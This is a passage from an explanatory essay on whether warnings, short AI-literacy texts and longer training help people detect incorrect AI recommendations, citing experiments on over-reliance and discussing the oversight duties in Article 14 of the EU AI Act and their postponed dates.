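The record should also include reviewers' objections to correct statements, since a team could catch all 20 planted errors by flagging everything. Before anyone relies on the report, someone has to remove every planted error that the reviewers missed. In a hospital, planting errors in copies of old reports would be safer, though doctors who know that no patient's care depends on them may read them differently.

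### Warnings and short training

Warnings take the least effort of these procedures, and are supposed to counter automation bias and overconfidence by reminding people that the AI can be wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short educational text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of secondary school. The text explained how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely, and gave examples of its mistakes. The control group read only a general introduction.

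The students then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommended answers, half of which were wrong. For each puzzle, they had to either accept the recommendation or choose a different answer.

| | General introduction | AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 17 | 19 |
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The drop in wrong answers accepted was not statistically significant, but the rise in correct answers rejected was. Calculated from these averages, d' fell from about 0.7 to 0.4 and the criterion from about 0.5 to 0.15. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of everything ChatGPT told them, without helping them see which answers were wrong. The two groups were right about whether to follow ChatGPT at similar rates, 62% in the control group and 57% in the other.

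The experiment didn't find an improvement, but with so few students, this is only weak evidence that there was none. A 95% interval for the change in wrong recommendations accepted runs from about 27 points fewer to 13 points more.

Taking longer to decide did not help students tell correct recommendations from wrong ones either. Students who spent longer on recommendations rejected more of them, whether the recommendations were correct or wrong. They found the right answer in only 22 of the 69 cases where they rejected a wrong recommendation. A reviewer who has to supply the correct figure, and not just reject the AI's, needs to know how to work it out.

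Encouraging scepticism had a similar result in two image-classification experiments by Peters and Scharlau at Paderborn University, described in TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*. Participants received AI advice that the researchers made worse as each experiment went on. Encouraging participants to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

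Other warnings have worked, however. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which reminders to verify an AI's output made people less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject correct advice. Morrill and Noetel found the same with a text that took five minutes to read. Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a short text explaining that the AI performed worse on data unlike its training data.

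Unlike a general warning, that last one identifies where to expect errors. A reviewer who learns that an AI often invents details in the care plan can lower their criterion for flagging errors there and leave it unchanged elsewhere. This should catch more errors with few extra false alarms, whereas a reminder that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every sentence. Specificity can't be the only reason warnings help, since Bo's reminders were general and still helped.

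Longer teaching may work better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop judged an AI's answers in a science task more accurately than an untrained group. The study had 116 participants, over three times as many as Puppart and Aru's. Two hours of training would be worth the time for a reviewer who will read reports for years, if the effect lasts and carries over to those reports. A workshop on school science probably wouldn't teach a radiologist which of an AI's suggestions are wrong.

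### Awareness as a legal requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that grade students' work. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override that output.

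These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as grading and recruitment, and the later date to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

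A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a notice on the screen or a short text in the manual. There is little evidence that this would reduce misses, and it could increase false alarms. Such a text may not even create awareness. Puppart and Aru's students reported knowing more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it after reading the longer text, but not significantly more about its limits and risks than the control group.

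Awareness also can't replace the source material, which a teacher needs to tell whether an AI's grade is right. Article 14's requirements on interpreting and overriding the output are therefore at least as important as awareness for catching errors, although the article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A school could measure the share its teachers catch by mixing some wrongly graded exercises into their ordinary work and counting how many they correct.
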